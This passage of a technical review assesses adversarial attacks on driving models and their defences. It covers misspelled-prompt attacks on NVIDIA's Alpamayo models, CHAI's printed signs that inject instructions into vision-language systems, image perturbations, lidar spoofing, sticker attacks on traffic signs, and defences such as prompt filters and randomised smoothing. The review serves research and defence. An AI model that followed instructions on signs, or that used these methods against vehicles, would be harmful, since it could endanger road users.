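The study counts an attack as successful if it causes a deviation, which may be harmless. Its analysis of behaviour just before incidents lists far fewer cases than there were successful attacks. For Alpamayo 1, it covers four clips with a collision, one with wrong-lane driving and six in which the vehicle left the road. For Alpamayo 1.5, it covers two wrong-lane clips, two off-road clips and no collisions. Teymoorianfard and colleagues put the increase in collisions for Alpamayo 1 at about three or four. Wrong-lane and off-road incidents also began 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average than with clean text.

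Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with a clean prompt, and in some comparisons it did so less often with corrupted text. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the attack from the model's instability.

Repeating the drives with the clean prompt would be a useful control, because the decoder starts from random numbers and two runs can differ even if every input is the same. The researchers subtract the deviation of a clean drive from that of the attacked one, but this does not remove the random difference between the two drives. They do not report how often a second clean drive would count as a successful attack.

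The problem is greater in the open-loop test, where a sample counts as a success if any of 100 tries succeeds. If random variation alone met the criterion once in 180 tries, about 43% of samples would count as successes. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's outputs less varied, which would lower the measured success rate even if the model remained just as sensitive to spelling mistakes.

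### Did reinforcement learning make successful attacks more dangerous?

Teymoorianfard and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves robustness overall but can make successful attacks more dangerous. Their main evidence comes from open-loop tests. When an attack on the path succeeded, the share of predicted paths that hit a recorded object rose from zero to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 9.8% to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1.

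But the attack succeeded on only about 22 samples for Alpamayo 1.5, compared with about 66 for Alpamayo 1. An increase of 10.7 points in 22 samples is two or three collisions. Across all samples, the attack added about 1.2 collisions per 100 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2.0 for Alpamayo 1. The newer model was therefore safer overall under this attack, although successful attacks on it did more harm on average.

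Even that greater harm may arise only because the average counts just the successful attacks. If a model learns to resist every attack that would cause a small error but stays vulnerable to a few that cause large ones, its average successful attack becomes more harmful, although no individual attack does. A fairer comparison would measure both models on the same samples, whether or not each attack succeeded.

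The numbers are smaller still for attacks on the reason. In Alpamayo 1.5, successful changes to the object, implication or planned action named in the reason raised the collision rate by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Each increase corresponds to about one sample, possibly the same one each time. The shortest predicted time to a collision also fell more than in Alpamayo 1, but by less than a tenth of a second.

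The closed-loop incidents show the opposite pattern, with four collisions for Alpamayo 1 and none for Alpamayo 1.5, but this difference could also be due to chance. The study therefore gives little reason to believe that reinforcement learning made attacks more dangerous.

### Two versions with several differences

NVIDIA's released model, *Alpamayo 1*, was not trained with reinforcement learning, according to its repository. The paper behind it describes a reinforcement learning stage, but NVIDIA did not release the weights from that stage. Teymoorianfard and colleagues are therefore right about whether each of the two models was trained with reinforcement learning.

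The models differ in other ways. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 uses a different backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and its training data include 17 named public datasets. It also accepts navigation instructions and answers questions about a scene. The model cards give 700,000 reasoning examples for Alpamayo 1 and 3 million for Alpamayo 1.5, but NVIDIA's later fact sheet gives 3 million for both.

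Any of these changes could explain why Alpamayo 1.5 handles misspelled prompts better. A model trained on many different questions and instructions has seen much more varied text than one that always receives nearly the same prompt. The newer backbone may also have been less sensitive to spelling before it was trained on any driving data.

NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with specific improvements in Alpamayo 1.5, but does not separate its effect from that of the other changes. The model card cites gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency, but these come from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The card still contains an editing note to get new figures from the 10-billion-parameter version.

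The controlled comparison did not test attacks, and the attack study had no such comparison. Researchers could combine the two approaches because NVIDIA has published the weights of Alpamayo 1 and code for reinforcement learning. They could train one copy further with reinforcement learning and another with the same amount of extra supervised learning, then attack both with the same prompts. They could also give a third copy corrupted prompts during reinforcement learning, which would test a simple form of adversarial training on a large driving model.

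### The text channel in a real car

Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify their attack by pointing to errors in speech recognition and in-car dialogue systems. But their main tests corrupt the model's default prompt, which no passenger needs to speak. A manufacturer can store this prompt in the software and check it for changes. Speech recognition also tends to replace a word with another real word rather than scramble its letters.

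Navigation instructions are a more plausible target than the default prompt because they change during a drive. Corrupting them instead changed Alpamayo 1.5's reason in 36.3% of samples and its path in 12.4%, close to the results for the default prompt. In many cars, however, these instructions would come from route-planning software, and an attacker would have to break into the vehicle to alter them.

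The study describes no separate safety layer. Closed-loop driving in AlpaSim includes a model of the car's motion and a controller that follows the planned path, according to *Alpamayo-R1*, but neither independently checks for obstacles. NVIDIA states in its repository that Alpamayo 1 is not a complete driving stack and lacks the redundant safety mechanisms that such a stack requires. The results therefore apply to the large model on its own, not to the student model that a car would run, which might not take text input.

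Longer reasons could delay the car's response even if the path stays correct. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s timing test on a workstation graphics card, planning takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which go to writing a reason of 40 tokens. Doubling the reason's length would raise the total to about 169 milliseconds, well above the target of 100. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. Limiting the number of tokens would prevent long delays, but the model would then have to plan from an unfinished reason.

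### Cleaning the prompt

As a defence, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built a filter that corrects the text before it reaches the model. The filter converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, replaces misspelled words with the closest entries in a small vocabulary, and then restores basic formatting. It adds almost no delay because it uses fixed rules rather than another language model.

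The filter cut the overall success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, a large improvement for such a simple measure. Some corrupted words may have survived the filter, or the model's own randomness may account for much of the remaining 42.8%. Repeated runs with the clean prompt would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Shorter prompts also made the attack less successful. Its success rate against the path was 15.4% with 12 tokens, 33.6% with 29 and 53.0% with 51. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the risk without a filter by keeping the prompt short.

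The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the filter against attackers who know about it. Removing punctuation from navigation text can also turn "1.5 km" into "15 km" unless the formatting step restores the decimal point. The filter cannot stop a correctly spelled malicious instruction. Both models largely ignored such instructions in the study, but the researchers tried only ten types and did not optimise the wording.

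### Instructions on printed signs

*CHAI* (2025) describes an attack in which text on a sign reaches the model through the camera. The attacker searches a dictionary for effective words, optimises the sign's appearance, and places the sign in the scene. The aim is a universal sign, which works in many scenes without a new calculation for each.

The attack changed the high-level decisions of a drone choosing where to land in an emergency, a driving agent called DriveLM, and an object-tracking system called CloudTrack. Its highest success rate was 93%. Printed signs also influenced a model's decisions in tests with a small robotic vehicle, so the attack does not require access to the software.

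Cleaning the text prompt would not help, because the words are in the image. Software could remove all text from the images, but a car has to read some signs. *CHAI* gives the example of signs held by people directing traffic at roadworks, which automated vehicles already struggle to interpret. A car must obey a road worker's "stop" sign and ignore the same word on an advertisement. To tell them apart, it has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, which is much harder than correcting the instruction's spelling.

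Changing a model's decision is only a component-level success, since a safety layer might overrule that decision. *CHAI*'s results also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because its three systems perform different tasks and are not versions of one model trained with and without it.

### Changes to the whole image

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks the driving model by altering its camera image. The method converts the image into a compressed representation, alters that representation slightly, and converts it back. It repeats this 50 times, each time moving the model's internal representation of the road further from the original while keeping the image natural-looking.

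They tested TransFuser, which Sahu and colleagues also attacked, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. An attack counts as successful if the predicted path leads to a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the lane. The attack succeeded in 87.1% of daytime scenes and 86.0% of night scenes on SimLingo, and in 88.2% of ordinary motorway scenes on TransFuser. A competing method reached 97.1% in the same motorway scenes, but it distorted the images enough for a person to notice easily.

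The attacker must be able to calculate gradients through the driving model's vision network and replace the camera image. Each altered image takes about 6.7 seconds to produce, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about 100 m, so an attacker could not calculate a new one for every frame while the car is moving. Zeng and colleagues report that images altered to mislead one model also mislead others. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare them on a public model, but would still have to get them into the car's video feed.

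Like TransFuser, SimLingo learned by imitating an expert driver, so the results are not evidence about reinforcement learning. Of the four driving models in this study and *ReasonBreak*, only Alpamayo 1.5 was trained partly by reinforcement learning, and the attack on it did not alter the images, which supply almost everything the model knows about the road. An image attack on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would therefore be far more informative about its robustness than another test with misspelled prompts.

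## Tests on real vehicles and the record of deployed fleets

A pattern that misleads a model on a stored image may stop working once somebody prints it and a moving camera films it in changing light. Tests on physical vehicles include these effects. Researchers have attacked reinforcement learning policies on toy robots, but their tests on full-size vehicles have targeted sensors and sign recognition. Driverless taxis also have a long record of ordinary driving, which is a good measure of safety but provides little evidence about attacks.

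### Toy robots and model cars

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) believe the attack in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* was the first of its kind on a physical robot. They attacked an Anki Vector, a toy robot that had learned to move around a walled playground using its camera. At each step it could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything.

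The researchers calculated a pattern meant to make the policy choose the worst of the three actions. They printed it, mounted it in five positions and turned the robot to 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. With the pattern directly in front, the attack succeeded 55% of the time if the attacker knew the network and 50% if the attacker could only query it. In the other four positions, the rates were 33% to 48% with knowledge of the network and 29% to 38% with queries alone.

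The lower rates are weak evidence of a working attack. A pattern that only made the policy choose at random among three actions would produce the target action a third of the time. Pan and colleagues list no rate for a random pattern or a blank sheet alongside these results. The rates also appear to count wrong actions at separate viewing angles, so they measure component-level success, even though the robot and the pattern were real.

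Duckietown, an educational platform with small robots and model streets, presents a lane-following study by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir that ran only in the platform's simulator. The attacks targeted the policy's training, by disturbing its observations or tampering with its rewards, so the study does not show what an attacker could do to a finished policy. Hosseini and Qadir leave tests on the physical robot, which would be more realistic, to future work.

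In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (2023), Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when it is moved from simulation to the physical world. They used a small radio-controlled car that drove around an indoor track with a learned, camera-based policy. They built a 3D model of the room from photographs, placed a square pattern in the model, and optimised the pattern to push the car off its path over a whole drive. They then tested the pattern on the real car, first by inserting it into the camera feed and then by showing it on a monitor.

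The car's total tracking error was 48 without an attack, 248 with the pattern in the camera feed and 76 with the pattern on the monitor. The pattern therefore added about 86% less error on the monitor than in the feed. The error with the monitor varied so much over five attacks (a standard deviation of 48) that the increase from 48 to 76 could be due to chance. But the car occasionally left the track when the monitor showed the attack pattern, which it never did with random patterns.

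*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* compares several attacks on a robot car that follows a track at 1 to 2 m/s. The car's network was trained on labelled images, not by reinforcement learning. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack.

In the only attack from outside the car, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track, which raised the average steering deviation from 0.018 to 0.274 on the car's steering scale. In the other attacks, the attacker already had access to the car's software. Directly replacing the steering command caused an average deviation of 0.72, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 1.22.

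A one-step gradient attack on the camera image caused a deviation of 0.27, and an iterative one caused 0.42. The stated limit allows large disturbances, of up to about 57 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. The iterative attack started from random noise of up to that size, and its ten steps could then move each pixel by only a tenth as much. Running the attack on the car's own processor also cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The noise and the lower frame rate may therefore explain much of the iterative attack's effect.

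### What changes at road speed

If both brake at 5 m/s², a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s stops in about 23 cm and a car travelling at 15 m/s stops in 22.5 m, a hundred times the distance at ten times the speed. To cause a collision, a pattern must therefore mislead the car from much farther away, where the pattern covers fewer pixels. Success from a few steps away on a playground does not show that a pattern would work at that distance.

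Steering errors, however, are far more dangerous for the car than for the robot. If an attack bends the vehicle's path into a curve with a radius of 50 m for one second, the robot drifts sideways by about 2 cm and the car by 2.25 m, enough to reach the next lane.

Delays also matter more at higher speeds. In the robot-car tests, an attack that delayed camera frames cut the frame rate by 75% but hardly changed the steering. At 7.5 frames a second, down from 30, the robot moves 20 cm between frames and the car moves 2 m. The robot-car study could not measure this effect at higher speeds, because above 3 m/s the robot's normal driving was too unsteady to distinguish clearly from the effect of an attack. It also recorded no collisions or lane departures.

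### Signs that fooled few commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the first paper to claim a successful attack on a production car, reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car's perception system in real driving conditions. The result comes from one car, so other car models may not make the same mistake.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors, and used each method to design patterns on each of two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs; one car could recognise both. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations of pattern,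 car and sign three times.

Every car recognised the untouched signs in all three runs. The pattern hid the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, and never in the other 28.

| Attack method | Success reported earlier against unfamiliar detectors | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
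| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The method with the best earlier results was the only one that never worked, although it had reportedly also succeeded against an unnamed commercial car. Results on academic detectors would therefore have led an engineer to prioritise the wrong attack, but two successes are too few to establish a reliable new ranking.

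The test conditions were easy for the cars, which approached at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from the sign. At that speed, a car has roughly 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the attacks might work more often at road speed. Three failures in a row for any one combination are also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

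An attack counted as successful in this test if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. The test did not measure whether a car would run a stop sign. A missing dashboard symbol may make no difference to a driver who sees the sign anyway.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that spot. The trackers in academic driving software typically drop a missing object within 3 seconds.

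This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single detection is enough to store it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the chance that the sign stays hidden all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with such a memory, published attack success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

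The same memory makes it easier to fool the car with a false sign. If a fake has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of the ten moments, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and the car then stores it. Real frames are not independent, so both figures exaggerate the effect, but a designer who adds memory to protect against hidden signs should still expect false signs to succeed more often.

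Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Something else must have protected the car without memory, perhaps a detector that differs more from the academic ones. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor.

### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar at 60 km/h

An attacker can disturb a lidar without access to the car by aiming laser pulses at it, but the pulses must hit a small moving target. In earlier tests, the target vehicle moved at no more than about 5 km/h.

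In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented tests at up to 60 km/h. On a private road, they used a roadside device to track an approaching car from about 110 m and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from the detection software. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian. Sensor B is one of the newer lidars that mark their own pulses to distinguish them from pulses from other sources, and the researchers designed a stronger attack for it.

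| Distance to the pedestrian | Sensor A, no attack | Sensor A, attack at 60 km/h | Sensor B, no attack | Sensor B, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

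The attack on sensor A clearly worked, and higher speeds did not weaken it. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car travelling at that speed that first detects a pedestrian 20 m ahead and takes half a second to respond would hit them at about 39 km/h.

For sensor B, Sato and colleagues report an attack success rate of 50% at 20 to 30 m, but the software missed the pedestrian just as often at that distance without any attack. The attack made a large difference only beyond 30 m. Comparison between the two sensors is uncertain because each used different detection software.

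No driving stack controlled the car in these fast tests. In separate demonstrations, the researchers attacked a small vehicle running Autoware. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car, but under attack it hit the mock car. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed stopped throughout the attack.

These failures are some of the strongest evidence in the field because they are system-level failures on a real vehicle. But they occurred at low speeds and with an older lidar that has a predictable scanning pattern, and Sato and colleagues describe what happened without giving a success rate. They consider a high-speed crash very likely to be feasible, but they base this on a sensor attack at 60 km/h and a stack failure at 5 km/h, which they did not test together.

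A commercial vehicle may also detect the pedestrian with other sensors, such as the cameras and radar on Waymo's cars, which this laser was not designed to disturb. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar in highly automated vehicles, and acknowledge that these companies may have their own countermeasures.

### False positions and false depths

Some driving stacks also use lidar to find the car's own position, by matching each scan to a stored map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked this step on real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, with all three of the popular methods they tested. An error this large could make a stored map of stop signs less reliable as a backup when a sign is hidden.

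Earlier attacks on position were less reliable in city streets and indoor spaces because these have many distinctive shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack that works in such places, and a defence. The defence estimates the car's movement from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and which a laser cannot reach. It detected the attacks and reduced the drift in position. Like emergency braking in OpenPilot, it relies on information that the attacker did not control.

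Mirrors can also interfere with lidar without any electronics. Besides the phantom vehicle described earlier, *Seeing is Deceiving* reports experiments in which mirrors hid real objects.

Stereo cameras estimate depth by comparing two images from slightly different positions. Stripes and other repeated patterns make it hard to match parts of one image to the other. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the vehicle ahead was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

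The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and they tested their defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. The university's account gives no speeds or success rates. According to the account, ordinary objects such as a striped fence can have the same effect, so manufacturers have a reason to fix the problem even if they don't expect attacks.

Digital test results for such patterns need particular caution. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures that had misled stereo systems in digital tests performed poorly when physically deployed.

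### What the mileage covers

Deployed fleets show how driving stacks behave at full speed with all their sensors and safety layers. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. According to company figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its vehicles have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

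Such comparisons depend on the choice of human drivers, roads and conditions. BGR does not explain the method, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result. Even a perfect comparison would describe only ordinary traffic. Human drivers are a poor benchmark for attacks on machines, because a laser that hides a pedestrian from a lidar does not hide the pedestrian from a person.

### Recalls without an attacker

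Waymo has also issued several recalls, mostly to change the software or restrict where the cars may drive. The table lists the recalls from December 2025 to November 2026.

| Recall | Problem | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 19 listed by the school district in Austin, Texas |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | One in San Antonio led to the recall |
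| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway work zones | At least 13 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 11 between October 1 and November 9 |
| November 2026 | Failing to follow manual traffic control | One collision in May |

None of these problems involved a disguised object or a disturbed sensor. In the flooding case, the software recognised the water and slowed the car but still let it drive in, according to the regulator's letter quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Accurate perception therefore does not guarantee a safe plan, and Waymo's validation layer did not stop the car from carrying out this unsafe one. The car was empty and nobody was hurt.

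The collision in May is more relevant to attacks that hide something. As AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) recounts it, a robotaxi stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic, rather than an attacker, then blocked its view of the officer for a few seconds, and that was enough for it to move forward into another vehicle. Three of the four cars in the sign tests kept a stop sign or speed limit in memory after it vanished, but this taxi did not keep obeying an officer it could no longer see.

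Some problems returned after a fix. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving over the work-zone incidents while it prepared an update. By October its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

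The school-bus violations also continued. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining nearly 3,000 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the remedy meant to stop them.

The regulator is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to a company statement reported by Motor1, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact. IBTimes UK describes the injuries as minor.

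Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the flooding recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated the share with the defect at 100%. When every car runs the same software, an attack that works on one may work on thousands. The company can also respond to all of them at once, and after the flood it gave every affected car an interim update on the same day. An attacker would therefore perhaps have only a short time to use a working attack once the company notices it.

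### People in the road and cars that stop together

Jumping in front of a robotaxi is an easier way to stop it than using a laser. In September 2026, a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, according to a video described in Carscoops' *PSA*. The vehicle stopped, and it stopped again when he repeated the trick. A Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes.

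In one widely shared video, a man could stop a Cybercab at will. The car hit nobody, but its stops created a hazard for the traffic behind it. Robustness to false observations would not prevent this, because the pedestrian is real and the car is right to stop. A single video cannot show how often this happens or how often such vehicles fail to stop in time.

A whole fleet can also stop at once. When large parts of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car, but it blocks streets when many cars do it in response to the same event. This was a power failure and not an attack, but it shows that the number of affected vehicles matters as well as what each one does, and tests with a single car cannot measure the effect of that number.

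### What a clean record would mean

Suppose a fleet had driven 200 million miles without a crash caused by an attack on its driving model. If such crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, or 1.5 crashes per 100 million miles for this fleet.

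The bound holds only for the conditions in which the fleet drove those miles. A fleet's software, cities and weather change over time, so a total of 200 million miles mixes the current system with older ones. The independence assumption also fails if one working attack spreads and affects many cars within days.

The rate of such crashes is the number of attempted attacks per mile multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. A low rate may mean that the cars resist attacks or that hardly anyone has tried. The table shows what we could conclude from the clean record about the probability that an attempt succeeds, assuming it is the same for every attempt.

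| Attempts during the 200 million miles | Highest success rate compatible with no crash (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Attempted attacks are hard to count. A sticker that fails to fool a car may leave no trace in its records. A successful attack may look like an ordinary software fault. The laser in Sato and colleagues' tests, for example, is invisible to the human eye, and investigators would find no damaged equipment. They would have to examine the raw sensor data and know what to look for. The absence of confirmed attacks from a crash database would therefore be weaker evidence that none had happened than the absence of brake failures, which leave broken parts.

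A company could learn more by attacking its own cars, because no amount of undisturbed driving would show how often an attack succeeds. If its engineers staged 100 independent attacks of one type on a closed track and none caused a failure, they could put that type's success rate below 3% under those conditions.

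## Which defences fit a real-time, safety-critical vehicle

When a staged attack succeeds, engineers need a defence that the car can run while it drives. Researchers have developed most defences for policies in simulators, where a slow calculation or a false alarm does no harm. On a motorway both can be dangerous, and simple arithmetic is enough to rule out some defences.

### What a defence costs at 30 m/s

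A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 3 m in 100 milliseconds. If a defence adds that much delay between the sensors and the brakes, the car brakes 3 m later in every emergency, attack or not. Assuming it brakes at 8 m/s², a car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle instead hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

A driving stack may leave little time for a defence to run. The robot car in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* had to process each frame within 33 milliseconds and turn camera input into motor commands within 100. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s timing test, planning alone took 99 milliseconds against a target of 100, so a defence that has to finish before planning starts would have 1 millisecond. A check that runs alongside the planner fits more easily, because it delays the car only if the car waits for the result.

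False alarms also add up quickly. A detector that checks for attacks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, that is 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 36,000 a day for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours. For the detector to average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, only one check in 36 million could give one.

Such low rates are hard to demonstrate. Even to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a detector would have to process about 30,000 clean samples without a false alarm. The samples must also be independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

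A defence should also leave normal driving unaffected and withstand an adaptive attacker. Engineers also have to be able to retest it after every software update, because evidence of robustness applies only to the version tested. Attacks developed against the old policy no longer show the worst case for the new one. Training new attackers is quick for a small policy but takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters.

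### Robustness built in during training

Adversarial training adds no computation while the car drives, since the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. In the SUMO studies, it prevented most collisions under attacks of limited size, but the cars drove somewhat more slowly. After an update, engineers have to repeat the tests and perhaps the training.

Another approach builds robustness into the network's structure with a *Lipschitz* limit, which caps how much the output can change when the input changes. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents SortRL, a policy network with a limit of 1, so changing every input number by up to 0.05 changes each action's score by at most 0.05. Each unit of the network uses only steps that cannot enlarge a change: it shifts its inputs by adjustable amounts,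 drops the minus signs, sorts the results by size and takes a weighted sum with fixed weights.

Suppose the network scores braking at 0.8 and holding speed at 0.6, and the policy takes the action with the higher score. An attacker must close the 0.2 gap to reverse the decision. A disturbance can lower one score and raise the other by at most its own size, so no disturbance below 0.1 can succeed. The car can calculate this guarantee with one subtraction per decision, and the same calculation works on the new scores after an update.

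These networks are hard to train directly by trial and error, so Nie and colleagues train an ordinary policy first. They then train the limited network to imitate the ordinary policy's decisions while keeping a wide gap between the two highest scores.

The guarantee is weakest when two actions score almost equally. Every sensible policy has to switch from holding speed to braking at some point, where the two scores are equal. If a policy starts braking when the gap falls below 20 m, no method can guarantee its decision at 20.5 m against an error of more than half a metre in the measured gap. A designer could make the car choose the more cautious action whenever the scores are close, but this only moves the switching point. Nie and colleagues tested SortRL on video games and simple control tasks with a short list of possible actions, so its value for a car with continuous steering and braking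 is unknown. Like other guarantees for small changes, SortRL's guarantee offers no protection when perception misses a car entirely.

### Many model calls for one decision

In an *ensemble*, several separately trained policies each make a decision, and the car uses the average or majority. An attack that fools one policy may not fool the rest, although networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses. The extra computation depends on the size of the model. Five copies of a policy with two layers of 256 units would add little load to a car's computer. Three copies of a model that takes 99 milliseconds to run would take about 300 milliseconds if run one after another, and a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m in that time. Running them at the same time avoids the delay but requires three times the hardware.

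*Randomised smoothing* uses one policy but calls it many times. The software makes many copies of the observation, adds different random noise to each, runs the policy on every copy and takes the most frequent action. A small deliberate change has little influence among larger random ones, and this leads to a guarantee. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the winning action has a probability of at least p, no disturbance smaller than

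σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The software must estimate p from samples. If all 100 noisy copies lead to braking, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a guaranteed size of 1.5σ. With 1,000 copies, the guaranteed size rises only to about 2.5σ.

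This trade-off is poor for the policies in the SUMO studies. An attacker who changes each of the 26 numbers by 0.05 creates a disturbance of 0.05 × √26, or about 0.25. Guaranteeing a decision against it with 100 copies requires a σ of about 0.17. If the software divides distances by 200 m, the distances in each copy are typically off by 34 m. A policy can hardly follow a car 20 m ahead with errors that large, and voting doesn't help because the policy decides on each noisy copy separately before the votes are counted.

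With a hundred copies per decision, ten decisions a second also require 1,000 policy calls a second. A small network can manage that, but a model that needs 99 milliseconds per call would take almost ten seconds to make one decision if the calls ran in sequence. Smoothing is more useful offline. Nie and colleagues mention two related methods, CROP and Policy Smoothing, for certifying trained policies. Engineers could run them overnight on recorded scenes and list the situations in which slight noise changes the decision.

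### Cleaning the input

Another defence is to filter observations before they reach the policy, to try to remove any disturbance. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared several filters on simulated robots, including the four-legged ant. Rounding maps each input number to the nearest of a set of fixed values. Vector quantisation replaces the whole list of numbers with the most similar of up to 500,000 stored lists. An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct the original observation from a disturbed one. The table shows the ant's average score under the same type of learned attack, first when the attacker did not know about the filter and then when it did.

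| Filter | No attack | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker aware of the filter | Time for 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | −962 | −962 | 91 s |
| Rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 719 | 91.5 s |
| Autoencoder | 6,002 | 1,384 | −154 | 92.5 s |
| Vector quantisation | 4,785 | 4,569 | 4,103 | 109.5 s |

The autoencoder lost most of its benefit when the attacker accounted for it, because a neural network in front of the policy gives the attacker one more network to exploit. Vector quantisation held up well but cut the normal score by 30%. Vector quantisation added about 0.4 milliseconds per decision and the autoencoder about 0.03, if each run lasted the usual 1,000 steps. These times come from a data-centre graphics card, and a car's computer may be slower.

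Vector quantisation scored only slightly higher than the penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, which needs no extra calculation while the policy runs. Averaged over three robots and all test conditions, the scores were 4,216 and 4,196. For camera images, comparing each input with hundreds of thousands of stored ones would take far more computation, and Luu and colleagues leave this case to future work.

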